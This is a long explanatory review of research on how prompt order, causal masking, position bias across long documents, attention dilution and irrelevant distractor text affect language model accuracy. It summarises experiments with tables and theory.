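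| Qwen3-Next-80B (LogiQA only) | no | 66.8% | 46.7% | 20.1 |
| Flan-T5 (average of four sizes) | yes | 68.0% | 65.7% | 2.3 |
| Dream 7B (chat version) | yes | 79.6% | 78.1% | 1.5 |
| BERT and relatives (six models) | yes | 21.7% | 21.7% | 0.0 |

BERT and its relatives are encoder-only models, trained to fill in blanks. Their gap of 0.02 points is the weakest evidence in the table, although it looks like the best. They scored below the 25% that guessing would give, and if a model can't do the test in either order, changing the order can't lower its score much.

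Flan-T5 has an encoder that processes the whole prompt without a mask and a decoder that produces the answer. With the passage first, it was about as accurate as the decoder-only models, and moving the passage lowered its accuracy by only 2.30 points. Dream is a diffusion language model, which starts from blanks and fills them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It did well in both orders, and it clearly used the passage, because it scored about 61% without one.

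FalconMamba, a recurrent model that has no attention and instead keeps a running summary of the text, lost even more than the transformers. The loss therefore comes from processing text strictly from left to right, and replacing attention with another left-to-right operation doesn't remove it. Qwen3-Next combines recurrent and attention layers, as many models released in 2026 do, and it had the largest gap, though Ok and Lee ran only one of the four tests on it.

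### Changing the connections inside a model

These models also differ in their training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the mask. Ok and Lee therefore changed the flow of information within the same 21 models.

First they kept the passage at the start and blocked only the attention from option tokens to passage tokens, by setting those scores to minus infinity. Accuracy fell from 69.26% to 42.46%, which shows that the models rely on these connections. A passage-last prompt gave 54.54%, so blocking does not closely reproduce its effect and must do some other damage as well. On SciQ, Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 97.8% to 24.5%, the level of guessing, although it gets about 93% with the passage last.

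In Ok and Lee's results for individual models, the Qwen models lost about 40 points on average, and the Llama and Gemma models about 12. Ok and Lee describe the drop as similar in all three model families, but these results don't support that.

Next they tried to repair the passage-last prompt. They ran each item in both orders and copied only the option vectors in the middle and later layers from the passage-first run into the passage-last run. Average accuracy rose by 6.0 points, and in some models this recovered almost the entire loss. Qwen3-4B, for example, went from 55.4% to 85.0% on RACE-M, close to the 86.8% it reached with the passage first.

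The six Llama models, however, got slightly worse on average. Ok and Lee observe that models with larger gaps gained more from the copied vectors, but Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 16.7 points and gained nothing. Perhaps Llama models compare the options with the passage in some other way. Copying the vectors gives strong evidence for the mask explanation in Qwen and most Gemma models, but none in Llama.

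A simpler fix worked for all 21 models. Ok and Lee repeated the options after the passage, so the second copy could attend to the passage. Accuracy rose by 8.2 points to 62.76%, recovering a little over half of what the models had lost. The Llama models also improved, so the order of information evidently matters for them too, even if the details differ.

### How much of the passage gets through

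When the passage came last, the 21 models did about as well as they did with no passage. The conclusion that they didn't use it holds only for this kind of test.

Ok and Lee also had ten of the models write short answers, without options to choose from, to questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD 2.0 dataset. On a 0-to-100 scale of word overlap with the correct answer, the models averaged 61.2 with the passage first, 49.5 with the question first and 17.3 without a passage. They clearly used the passage in both orders, which fits the mask explanation, since a model can copy a phrase from the passage without comparing it to four options whose vectors it computed earlier. The gap between the two orders also shows that the effect isn't a quirk of multiple-choice scoring. When the researchers added four similar passages that did not contain the answer, that gap grew from 11.7 points to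 15.1.

Some of the finer results fit the explanation less well. Moving the passage to the end lowered accuracy by about 19 to 22 points when the correct option was A, B or C, but by only 9.9 points when it was D. Ok and Lee suggest that this is because D is closest to the passage, but the mask hides the passage from D as completely as from A. A habit, learned in training, of choosing the last option when in doubt would produce the same pattern.

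The gap was also much larger on the two RACE tests, at 21 to 25 points, than on LogiQA and SciQ, at 6 to 7. Ok and Lee attribute this to the longer passages in RACE, but the tests also differ in difficulty. The models got only 39% on LogiQA even with the passage first, and still got 87% on SciQ with the passage last, so neither test left much room for a large drop.

### Which direction matters

The mask explains why order matters, but it is also consistent with question-first prompts doing better, since they let the model process the passage with the question in view. In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) put the question both before and after the passage to test whether this helps. Compared with a question only at the end, this lets the model use the question while processing the passage and removes nothing.

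It made no significant difference in tests of five models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3, on 500 questions from each of three datasets. On HotPotQA, which requires combining several facts, DeepSeek V3 scored 63% either way. Repeating the question three or five times didn't help significantly either. On ordinary reading questions, then, the models seem to gain a lot when the question and options can draw on the passage, but little from the reverse.

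Models that take images also tend to do better when the question comes last. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) compares prompts with the question before or after the picture, and four of the five models tested did clearly worse with the question first. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 8.1 points on one test and 9.5 on another. On a test that asks whether an object is in the picture, LLaVA-1.5, an older model, answered "Yes" to every question when the question came first. It scored 50%, compared with 87.1% when the question came last.

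### Sending the whole prompt twice

In some tasks, the model does need the question to process the earlier material. One is the name-list task on which Leviathan and colleagues saw a striking gain from sending the prompt twice. The question comes last in that prompt, so in the first copy the model processes the names without any indication that it will have to count. In the second copy, the vector for each name can draw on both the question and the complete list.

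Leviathan and colleagues used a lenient threshold for significance, a p-value below 0.1. If repetition had no effect, around seven of their 70 comparisons would still pass it by chance, and about half of those would be losses. They found 47 gains and no losses, which is far from what chance would produce.

Their multiple-choice tests also provide a check on the mask explanation. They put the question before the options in one version and after them in the other. In the second version, the model has to process the options before it reaches the question, so repetition should help more, and it did.

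Sending the prompt three times often worked better than sending it twice, both on the name list and on a similar task that asks which item stands between two others. This doesn't follow directly from the mask, because two copies are enough for every part of the prompt to reach every other part. A third copy may help because it can draw on vectors that already reflect the whole prompt.

Repeating the prompt roughly doubles the text a model has to process, but Leviathan and colleagues found that it didn't make replies longer. Replies were noticeably slower only with the Claude models, and only for very long prompts.

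### Why written-out reasoning helps

Repetition added little when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, probably because everything a model writes comes after the whole prompt, so each new token can draw on all of it. With the ferry passage at the end, the model might write that the ferry runs only at weekends in January, and that Sunday is the only weekend day among the options. Each of those tokens goes through every layer, and later tokens can draw on the results, so the model no longer has to make the comparison in one pass at the last position. It has also, in effect, repeated the relevant option after the passage, as Ok and Lee did by hand.

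Reasoning models often repeat the question without being asked. In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that three open models began by restating it in 71–86% of their solutions to school mathematics problems. In a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, solutions that started with a restatement were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the others. This is weak evidence that restating helps, since the model may restate easier problems more often.

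A better test was to insert a restatement of the question into solutions that had failed. This raised accuracy by 7.9 to 10.4 points in two reasoning models but did not help a model without reasoning training. So although the mask allows later tokens to draw on a second copy of the question, the copy is useful only if the model has learned to use it.

Ok and Lee report that step-by-step reasoning halved the accuracy gap between the two orders in their 21 models, from 14.72 points to 7.47. However, accuracy was lower with reasoning in both orders, at 58.11% with the passage first and 50.64% with the passage last, and the gap shrank because the passage-first order lost more. The researchers scored the written-out answers by a different method, so the levels aren't strictly comparable, but these figures don't show that reasoning improved accuracy in either order.

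Their results for Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, are much more convincing. They tested a preview version with its built-in reasoning switched off, first asking for a direct answer and then for step-by-step reasoning:

| Gemini 3 Flash | Passage first | Passage last | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 87.35% | 75.50% | 66.43% |
| Step by step | 92.90% | 90.93% | 72.89% |

Gemini's direct answers showed a gap of nearly 12 points, so the effect isn't limited to small models. Gemini also wrote out its choice, so the result doesn't depend on reading the probabilities of four letters. Unlike the small models, it did much better with a passage at the end than with no passage, scoring 9 points higher.

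Reasoning then reduced the gap to about 2 points. The gap should narrow somewhat as scores approach 100%, but accuracy with the passage placed last rose by more than 15 points. Without a passage, reasoning added only 6.5 points, so most of the improvement probably came from using the passage better.

### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from small models or from models of early 2025. In *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter*, Amina Akhmedova reran Leviathan and colleagues' experiment on 13 models, most of them newer. On the name list, repeating the prompt raised scores by an average of 46 points for models with reasoning off and 10 points for those with reasoning on.

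Reasoning and repeating the prompt each helped GPT-5.4 find the item between two others, but using both worked less well than repetition alone. The model scored 26% when it answered directly, 47% with reasoning, 75% with a repeated prompt and 61% with both. Of the 15 cases in which repetition did significant harm, 13 involved reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, lost 8 points on competition mathematics.

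These numbers need some caution because they come from the blog of orq.ai, a company whose own platform ran the tests, and each test had only 100 questions. Akhmedova counts 100 significant gains in 170 comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with averages that moved by about five points or less on four of the six tests when the prompt appeared twice. The large gains on the two list tasks, and the much smaller ones with reasoning, are easier to believe because they agree with the earlier results.

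Developers run their own tests, mostly unpublished, and they don't all give the same advice on placement. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends putting long documents near the top of a prompt, above the question and instructions. An earlier version of Anthropic's advice mentioned improvements of up to 30% from putting the question at the end, especially with several complex documents, but the current advice gives no figure. Google's *Long context*, a guide to Gemini, also recommends putting the question at the end in most cases, especially when the prompt is long.

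OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* gives different advice. It recommends putting instructions both above and below a long text, or above it if they appear only once. An instruction such as "Answer only from these documents" loses little by coming first because, unlike a question, it doesn't have to be compared with anything in the documents. This may explain the advice even though GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before it answers, which might otherwise favor putting everything important at the end. OpenAI may also have trained the model on prompts that begin with instructions. Either way, a rule based on reading tests doesn't necessarily apply to every part of a prompt.

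OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* has no advice on where to put documents. One reason may be that GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model it covers, can't run with reasoning off. Anthropic also keeps reasoning on in its strongest models, although most of them can still answer an easy question directly. None of the experiments described here includes these models. If they behave like Gemini 3 Flash, the order should matter little when they reason at length. It could still matter when they answer directly, or when a developer turns reasoning off in a cheaper model such as GPT-6 Luna.

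Putting the document first can save computation even when it doesn't affect accuracy. The software can reuse the document's stored keys and values for a second question. If the question comes first, the software has to process the whole document again for each new question.

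## Finding a fact in the middle of a long document

Suppose a tenant pastes a 60-page lease into a chatbot and then asks how much notice the landlord has to give. The answer is in one sentence, which could be on page 1, 30 or 60. Because the question comes after the lease, the model can draw on that sentence wherever it appears. Even so, the models of 2023 were often better at using a fact near the start or end of a text than one in the middle. The tendency to use information more or less depending on its position is called position bias, and this form of it is known as "lost in the middle".

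### The 2023 experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave six models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages of up to 100 tokens. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were the most relevant passages a search program could find that didn't contain it. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different positions and kept the rest in the same order. They always took the most probable next token, so random sampling didn't affect the answers.

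With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, three of the models scored as follows:

| Place of the passage with the answer | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 1.3 | LongChat 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage. Given only the passage containing the answer, it got 88.3% right.

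The well-known U-shaped curve comes mainly from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Claude 1.3's accuracy varied by only about 4 points, and LongChat's barely recovered towards the end of the input. GPT-4, which the researchers tested on 500 of the questions, was more accurate overall, but its accuracy still followed a U-shaped curve.

Replacing the other passages with random ones raised accuracy but didn't flatten the curve. Shuffling the other passages and telling the models that the order was random didn't flatten it either. Versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude with longer context windows gave almost the same results as the ordinary versions.

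The smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, favoured only the end of the text, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion favoured both ends. Flan-UL2's encoder has no causal mask, and its performance varied by just 1.9 points on texts no longer than those it had trained on. It still did worse in the middle of longer texts, so the causal mask can't be the only cause.

### How far current models still show it

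By 2024 the curve had changed for many models. *HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, placed a fact at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The models mostly did best when the fact was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

More recent results differ so much between models that no single curve describes them. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 extracted facts almost perfectly from every depth. GPT-5 mini's accuracy dropped to about 80% for facts exactly halfway through the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest U-shaped curve. Its accuracy at drawing conclusions from the facts fell to nearly 50% in the middle and recovered towards the end.

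Some curves that researchers call U-shaped fit the description poorly. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports one for six model variants and 2,196 questions and instructions about patient records. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, for answers 20–30% of the way through a record, and lowest, at 37.6%, for those 70–80% of the way through. A U-shaped curve would peak at both ends and be lowest near the middle. Average accuracy in the middle two-fifths of the records was 43.2%, only 2 points lower than the 45.2% elsewhere. Accuracy clearly varied with location, but "lost in the middle" describes the pattern poorly. The answers also seem to have been left where they occurred in the records, so questions about different parts may have differed in difficulty.

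Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, varied position and length separately. They put a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of prompts of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. They tested five models with prose from Wikipedia and the news as the surrounding text. For three of the models, accuracy in the middle stayed within 4 points of accuracy at the end at every length. GLM-4.7-FlashX was 14 points less accurate in the middle than at the end at 64,000 tokens, a difference that could be due to chance, since each condition had only 50 problems. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, was about 30 points less accurate in the middle at both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

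The researchers also surrounded the problem with other mathematics problems and their solutions. Six of the nine models they tested this way gave these results:

| Model | 8,000 tokens: end | 8,000 tokens: middle | 64,000 tokens: end | 64,000 tokens: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90% | 4% | 94% | 0% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 84% | 96% | 8% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 98% | 90% | 100% | 68% |
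| GLM-5.1 | 98% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% |

Accuracy stayed high when the fact was at the end, so length alone did no visible harm here. The MiMo models lost accuracy when the document was long and the fact was in the middle. MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points in the middle at 8,000 tokens, 24 at 32,000 and 88 at 64,000. Its successor lost much less, and the last three models in the table hardly changed.

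All nine models did worse in the middle when the surrounding problems had no solutions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the cause may be confusion between similar questions rather than position bias.

Developers publish little that would settle the question. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven families of long-context tests in the main results tables of four recent releases and found none of them. The tests described here also do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

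### Longer inputs

Even a model that handles every position equally well may get worse as the text grows. Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, for *Context Rot*, a 2025 report from the database company Chroma. They found that the models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

Newer models can take in a lot of text before they start missing facts. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) built a fictional reference work with 8,780 entries and tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on excerpts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall stayed nearly perfect up to roughly 64,000–128,000 tokens, then dropped sharply. How much it dropped depended partly on the text's formatting. A 60-page lease, at perhaps 40,000 tokens, is below that range.

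The models also failed in a way that users can easily notice, with refusals to answer rising from 0% to between 79% and 90% near the limit of what a model could handle. In 5,760 questions about facts that the text didn't contain, no model invented an answer. Zhang and colleagues observed failures that are harder to spot. In the five older models, 76% of wrong answers to a problem in the middle matched the correct answer to some other problem in the prompt. A tenant who gets the notice period from the wrong clause may not know to look up the right one, as they would if the chatbot had refused to answer.

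### Why influence gathers at both ends

As the example of "the river bank" showed, the causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the last position. Suppose, for example, that a text has four tokens and each attends equally to itself and to every token before it. The second token then gives a weight of 1/2 to each of the first two, the third gives 1/3 to each of the first three, and the fourth gives 1/4 to each of the four.

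After one layer, all four tokens have the same influence on the last position. In the second layer, the last position again averages four vectors, but these are now mixtures. The first token makes up all of the first mixture, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. Its total influence is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}\right)=0.52$$

The fourth token appears only in its own mixture, so its influence is 1/4 × 1/4, or 0.06.

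This calculation leaves out residual connections. The table shows what happens when each layer averages the attention update with the token's own vector:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 layers, half attention | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 layers, half attention | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
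| 10 layers, one-tenth attention | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

Two layers that divide attention equally among the tokens they can see already produce a U-shaped curve, because the causal mask gives extra weight to the first token and the residual connection to the last. With ten layers, the U shape survives only if each layer mixes in a small amount of attention. Three recent theories differ mainly in how they treat this mixing.

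### Three theories of position bias

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu and colleagues studied attention without residual connections, as in the first row. They assumed one attention head per layer and parameters within fixed bounds, but allowed unequal attention weights. They proved that as layers are added, the first token's influence on every position approaches 1 and the influence of all other tokens shrinks exponentially. Sliding-window attention slows this but doesn't prevent it.

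They also considered positional encodings that favour nearby tokens. In one version, the influence of a token $x$ places back is, up to constant factors,

$$\binom{t+x}{x}e^{-mx}$$

where $t$ is roughly the number of layers and $m$ is the strength of the preference for nearby tokens. The first factor counts the routes through the layers and grows with distance, while the second shrinks. Their product peaks at about $x=t/(e^m-1)$. With ten layers and $m=0.8$, the value used in the paper's experiments, the peak is about 8 tokens before the last. In a long text, this gives a hump, not a U.

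Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, added residual connections and studied networks before any training. Their queries and keys are random, so the attention scores are close to zero and the weights almost equal, much as in the four-token example. Chowdhury also left out normalization and the small networks that process each token separately, and assumed that every layer mixes in the same share of attention. This gives an exact formula for any number of layers and tokens. For attention alone, in a very long text, the influence at a fraction $x$ of the way through is

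$$\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

where $H$ is the number of layers. With two layers, the value is 2.30 a tenth of the way through the text, 0.69 halfway and 0.11 nine-tenths of the way. Residual connections add a separate spike at the last token.

Chowdhury tested this on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with texts of 2,048 tokens, measuring how strongly a small change to each token's starting vector would affect the final vector. Plotted by token position, the influence formed a U that closely matched the theory, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. The U remained after training, with the highest influence about 1,000 times the lowest, up from about 100 times before training.

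In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) let the share of attention vary from layer to layer. They proved that the causal mask shifts influence towards the start of the input, while stronger residual connections and positional encodings that favour recent tokens shift it towards the end. The proofs assume that a later token's attention is never weighted more towards the start than an earlier token's, which was very nearly true in the models they examined.

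They also showed that in an infinitely deep network, the first token takes over completely if the attention shares of all the layers add up to infinity, as they do when every layer has a share of one-tenth. This doesn't happen if the total is finite, as with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

To test the theory, the researchers measured these shares in ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and used the shares to predict each token's influence. The average error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible mismatch). It was 0.62 when they ignored residual connections and 0.60 when they gave every layer a share of one-half. Most of the test texts had only 256 tokens, but they also ran tests with 2,048.

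### Where the theories disagree

Chowdhury considers Herasimchyk and colleagues' argument partly circular, because they take the attention shares from trained models and so can't show that the bias comes from the design alone. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that their estimates of the shares don't use the influence they are trying to predict, and that even with a constant share, as in Chowdhury's theory, the first token eventually dominates, as the third row of the table suggests. Both points seem fair. Chowdhury gives better evidence that a U can exist before training, but Herasimchyk and colleagues explain trained models better.

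They also differ on positional encodings. Chowdhury argues that adjusting RoPE treats only a symptom of the problem, since RoPE has no effect on the U in an untrained network. But that result depends on the queries and keys being random. Rotating a random vector gives another random vector, whereas training can produce queries and keys for which the rotation matters. Wu and colleagues and Herasimchyk and colleagues find that positional encodings can favour recent tokens.

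### Influence is not accuracy

A more serious objection is that none of this directly concerns finding facts. An untrained network has a U-shaped pattern of influence but can't answer a question about any part of the text. The measurements are also averages over many texts, so they show how much a position usually matters, not how much it matters when a question is about the text there. The induction head described earlier can give one token almost all its weight because the key matches the query. A sentence on page 30 of a lease might likewise have little influence on most replies and still determine the answer to a question about notice.

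Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to accuracy for future work. Chowdhury also says that influence doesn't directly measure accuracy, but argues that the middle is harder to learn from because it has little influence. Training adjusts the parameters using signals that pass back through the same connections, so the signal from the middle is weaker. This argument is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Chowdhury found that the U persisted through a model's first 100 training steps, but didn't test whether the model was slower to learn to retrieve facts from the middle.

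Wu and colleagues measured accuracy in small networks that had to find a label among eight pairs of items and labels. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere during training, the networks favoured the start, and deeper ones did so more strongly. Accuracy formed a U shape, higher at both ends than in the middle, only when the training data always put the answer at the start or the end. The researchers suggest that ordinary writing may have a similar effect, since people often put important information there.

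The design of transformers probably gives the beginning and end of a document an initial advantage, but whether this affects answers depends heavily on training. That would explain why some current models are clearly better at finding facts near either end than in the middle, while others show hardly any difference, even though they all process text from left to right.

The U also resembles a pattern in human memory, in which people best remember the first and last items on a list. But this doesn't show that models forget as people do, because in a model with full attention, the keys and values from the middle are still available when it answers.

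### Attention sinks

Many trained models put a large share of their attention weight on the first token, even when it has little to do with the text's meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The heads that Gao and Gao studied did this when they had no label to retrieve, because a head's attention weights must sum to one.

Wu and colleagues link attention sinks to the mask, because the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. If the mask lets all tokens attend to the first few, sinks form on all of those. Chowdhury goes further and calls the first token's accumulated influence the true origin of sinks. But in Chowdhury's untrained network, every layer spreads its weights evenly, so no layer has a sink. The mask may explain why the first token is a convenient place for spare weight, but the weight collects there only through training.

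A sink can also receive a lot of weight but contribute little information, since its value vector may be close to zero. High attention weights on the first token are therefore not evidence that the model relies on that token's content.

### How length dilutes attention

As described earlier, a useful token gets a smaller share of attention in a longer text. If it has a score of 5 and $n$ other tokens have a score of 0, its attention weight is

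$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+n}$$

This is about 60% for 100 other tokens, 13% for 1,000 and 1.5% for 10,000.

Dilution affects every position equally, so it can't produce a U on its own, but it can magnify a small disadvantage. Suppose a fact gets a score of 10 near the end of the text but only 8 in the middle. Among 100 other tokens, its weight is 99.5% near the end and 97% in the middle, a difference that would hardly affect the answer. Among 10,000, the weights are 69% and 23%. This may partly explain why MiMo-v2-Flash did so much worse in the middle of longer prompts.

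Dilution doesn't fully explain the effect of length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance still fell when models could attend only to the relevant tokens, leaving nothing to dilute them. It fell by a similar amount when all the relevant evidence came just before the question. Perhaps models have had less training on tokens so far from the start. Zhang and colleagues found no such loss for problems at the end, but their problems may have been too easy to reveal it.

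*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes another bottleneck, called over-squashing. A vector has the same number of entries however much text it represents, so some information may be lost even if the model attends to it.

### What helps

Training can counteract dilution by raising the scores of relevant tokens, and it can also weaken position bias. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) argues that models neglect the middle because their training doesn't sufficiently emphasize that important information can be anywhere. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on questions about segments of about 128 tokens within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, which largely overcame the loss in the middle. They changed only the training data, so the architecture doesn't make the loss inevitable.

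Further training on long texts has a similar effect. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model, through such training. In texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model at first gave correct answers especially low probability when the relevant fact was 30–80% of the way through. This weakness shrank considerably as training continued.

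Sparse attention reduces the number of tokens competing for attention weight. Among a million tokens with a score of 0, one with a score of 5 gets about 0.015% of the weight. If a layer first selects 2,048 tokens, including that one, its share rises to about 7%. Three of the four newest models that Zhang and colleagues tested use sparse attention, but they also differ from the older ones in training, so the results don't show which change helped.

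A user can get some of the same benefit by asking the model to quote the relevant passages before it answers. The quotation puts the evidence close to the answer and turns a long task into a shorter one. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, this method improved GPT-4o's results on a set of long-context tests by up to 4%. Quoting also gives the tenant a sentence to check against the original lease.

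Cutting out the middle of a document is a poor way to shorten it. As *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out, text that is hard for a model to use may still contain the answer, and the model can't find a notice period on page 30 if the software has removed that page.

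## Adding an irrelevant paragraph to a problem

A distractor is text in the context that the model doesn't need for the answer, and it can spoil the answer even in a short prompt. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 problems in graduate microeconomics, each with and without a distractor of about 37 words. The distractor looked as if it might matter, but it changed neither the correct answer nor the method for finding it. Accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower with the distractor, and it fell for 37 of the 38 models.

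### The economics exam

The problems cover topics such as monopoly, labour supply and price ceilings, and a typical one is 226 words long. Akimitsu asked for an explanation in half of the prompts and sent each prompt five times in separate conversations, which produced 45,402 scored answers. A fixed rule graded the simplest answers, and another model, Grok 4.3, graded the rest.

All the models ran in their default mode. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 15 others reason by default. Another 16, including GPT-5.4 and all the Claude models in the study, reason only when a developer turns reasoning on.

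| Default behaviour | Models | Without the passage | With the passage | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 |
| Can reason, but didn't here | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 |
| Has no reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the differences between the drops could be due to chance. But the groups started at different levels of accuracy. The first group lost 17% of its starting accuracy, and the last lost 31%. Reasoning didn't prevent the damage, though it may have reduced it. A better test would run the same models with reasoning on and off.

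The design's main strength is that it compares each problem with itself, so neither a problem's difficulty nor a model's memory of it can explain the drop. Random sampling can't explain the drop either, since it would raise accuracy about as often as lower it. The grading also seems sound. A second model agreed with Grok on 97.6% of a sample, and the drop was larger, at 21 points, among answers graded by the fixed rule.

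The biggest weakness is that Akimitsu didn't try a neutral passage of the same length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of distraction from the effect of adding any text at all. The problems are unpublished, to keep them out of training data, so most readers can't judge how misleading the passages are. The study also covers only one subject and none of the strongest models of late 2026.

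A user would have trouble spotting these errors, because the models mostly gave coherent arguments for their wrong answers. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, adding the passage lowered the share of responses with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the final answer still followed from the reasoning about as often (84.6% with the passage and 85.9% without it).

In separate conversations, the models also rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10. On average, they rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. A low difficulty rating also isn't the same as confidence in an answer, so the words "more confident" in the paper's title overstate the result.

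The passage lowered accuracy most on problems that the models had rated easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter compared with 6.1 in the hardest. Part of this difference arises because, in 42% of cases in the hardest quarter, the model never solved the problem even without the passage, so its accuracy could not fall.

### Which passages do harm

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already shown the effect in school mathematics in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. Their test, GSM-IC, adds one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 problems, in many variations. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months and wants to know what a year's supply costs. The added sentence mentions that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. The correct answer is $48, but in one attempt the model applied the ten months to Maria's soap and answered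 $960.

Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones when it worked step by step. It solved every tested variation of only 6 of the 100 problems. These figures may slightly overstate the effect because the researchers chose problems that models could already solve, so almost any change was more likely to lower the scores than raise them.

The added sentence did more harm when it was on the same topic as the problem. Codex solved 63.1% of the problems in that case, compared with 80.7% when the sentence was about something else, such as a person's shoe size. Sentences that mentioned a character from the problem also did more harm than those that used a new name.

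Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, include the comparison that is missing from the economics study. They added clauses of matched length to school mathematics problems and had the models work step by step:

| Added clause | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Neutral description without numbers | 94.1% | 85.6% |
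| Neutral description with the distractor's numbers | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Plausible distractor | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Extra text on its own had almost no effect. Adding numbers did some harm, and the same numbers did much more harm when the clause containing them seemed relevant to the calculation.

Much longer distractors show a similar pattern. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on NoisyBench, a collection of existing tests with added text. The text was either random documents, an unrelated chat, or material that resembled the question but didn't help to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as follows on the six tests of ordinary questions and problems:

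| Test | Nothing added | Random documents | Unrelated chat | Look-alike text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA (facts from web searches) | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MultihopRAG (facts from several documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| MuSiQue (facts from several documents) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBEH-Mini (logic) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
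| GPQA (graduate science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Plain average | 79.9 | 75.1 | 74.4 | 53.8 |

Lee and colleagues give lower averages of 77.8, 70.8, 62.5 and 48.0. These averages also cover tests of social bias, self-preservation and tool use, and they are harmonic means, which a few low scores can pull down sharply. The scores in the table are more lenient than ordinary accuracy because, on many tests, a model got several attempts at a question and needed only one correct answer.

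Look-alike text lowered the plain average by 26 points, but nearly all of that drop came from three tests. In science and competition mathematics, it lowered scores about as much as random documents did. Still, all seven models had their lowest average across the six tests when the added text was look-alike text.

Length must account for some of the drop in performance, since most of the distractors were over 12,000 tokens long. But when Lee and colleagues mixed different kinds of distractor without increasing the total length, scores fell further. Accuracy also fell as the added text became more similar to the question.

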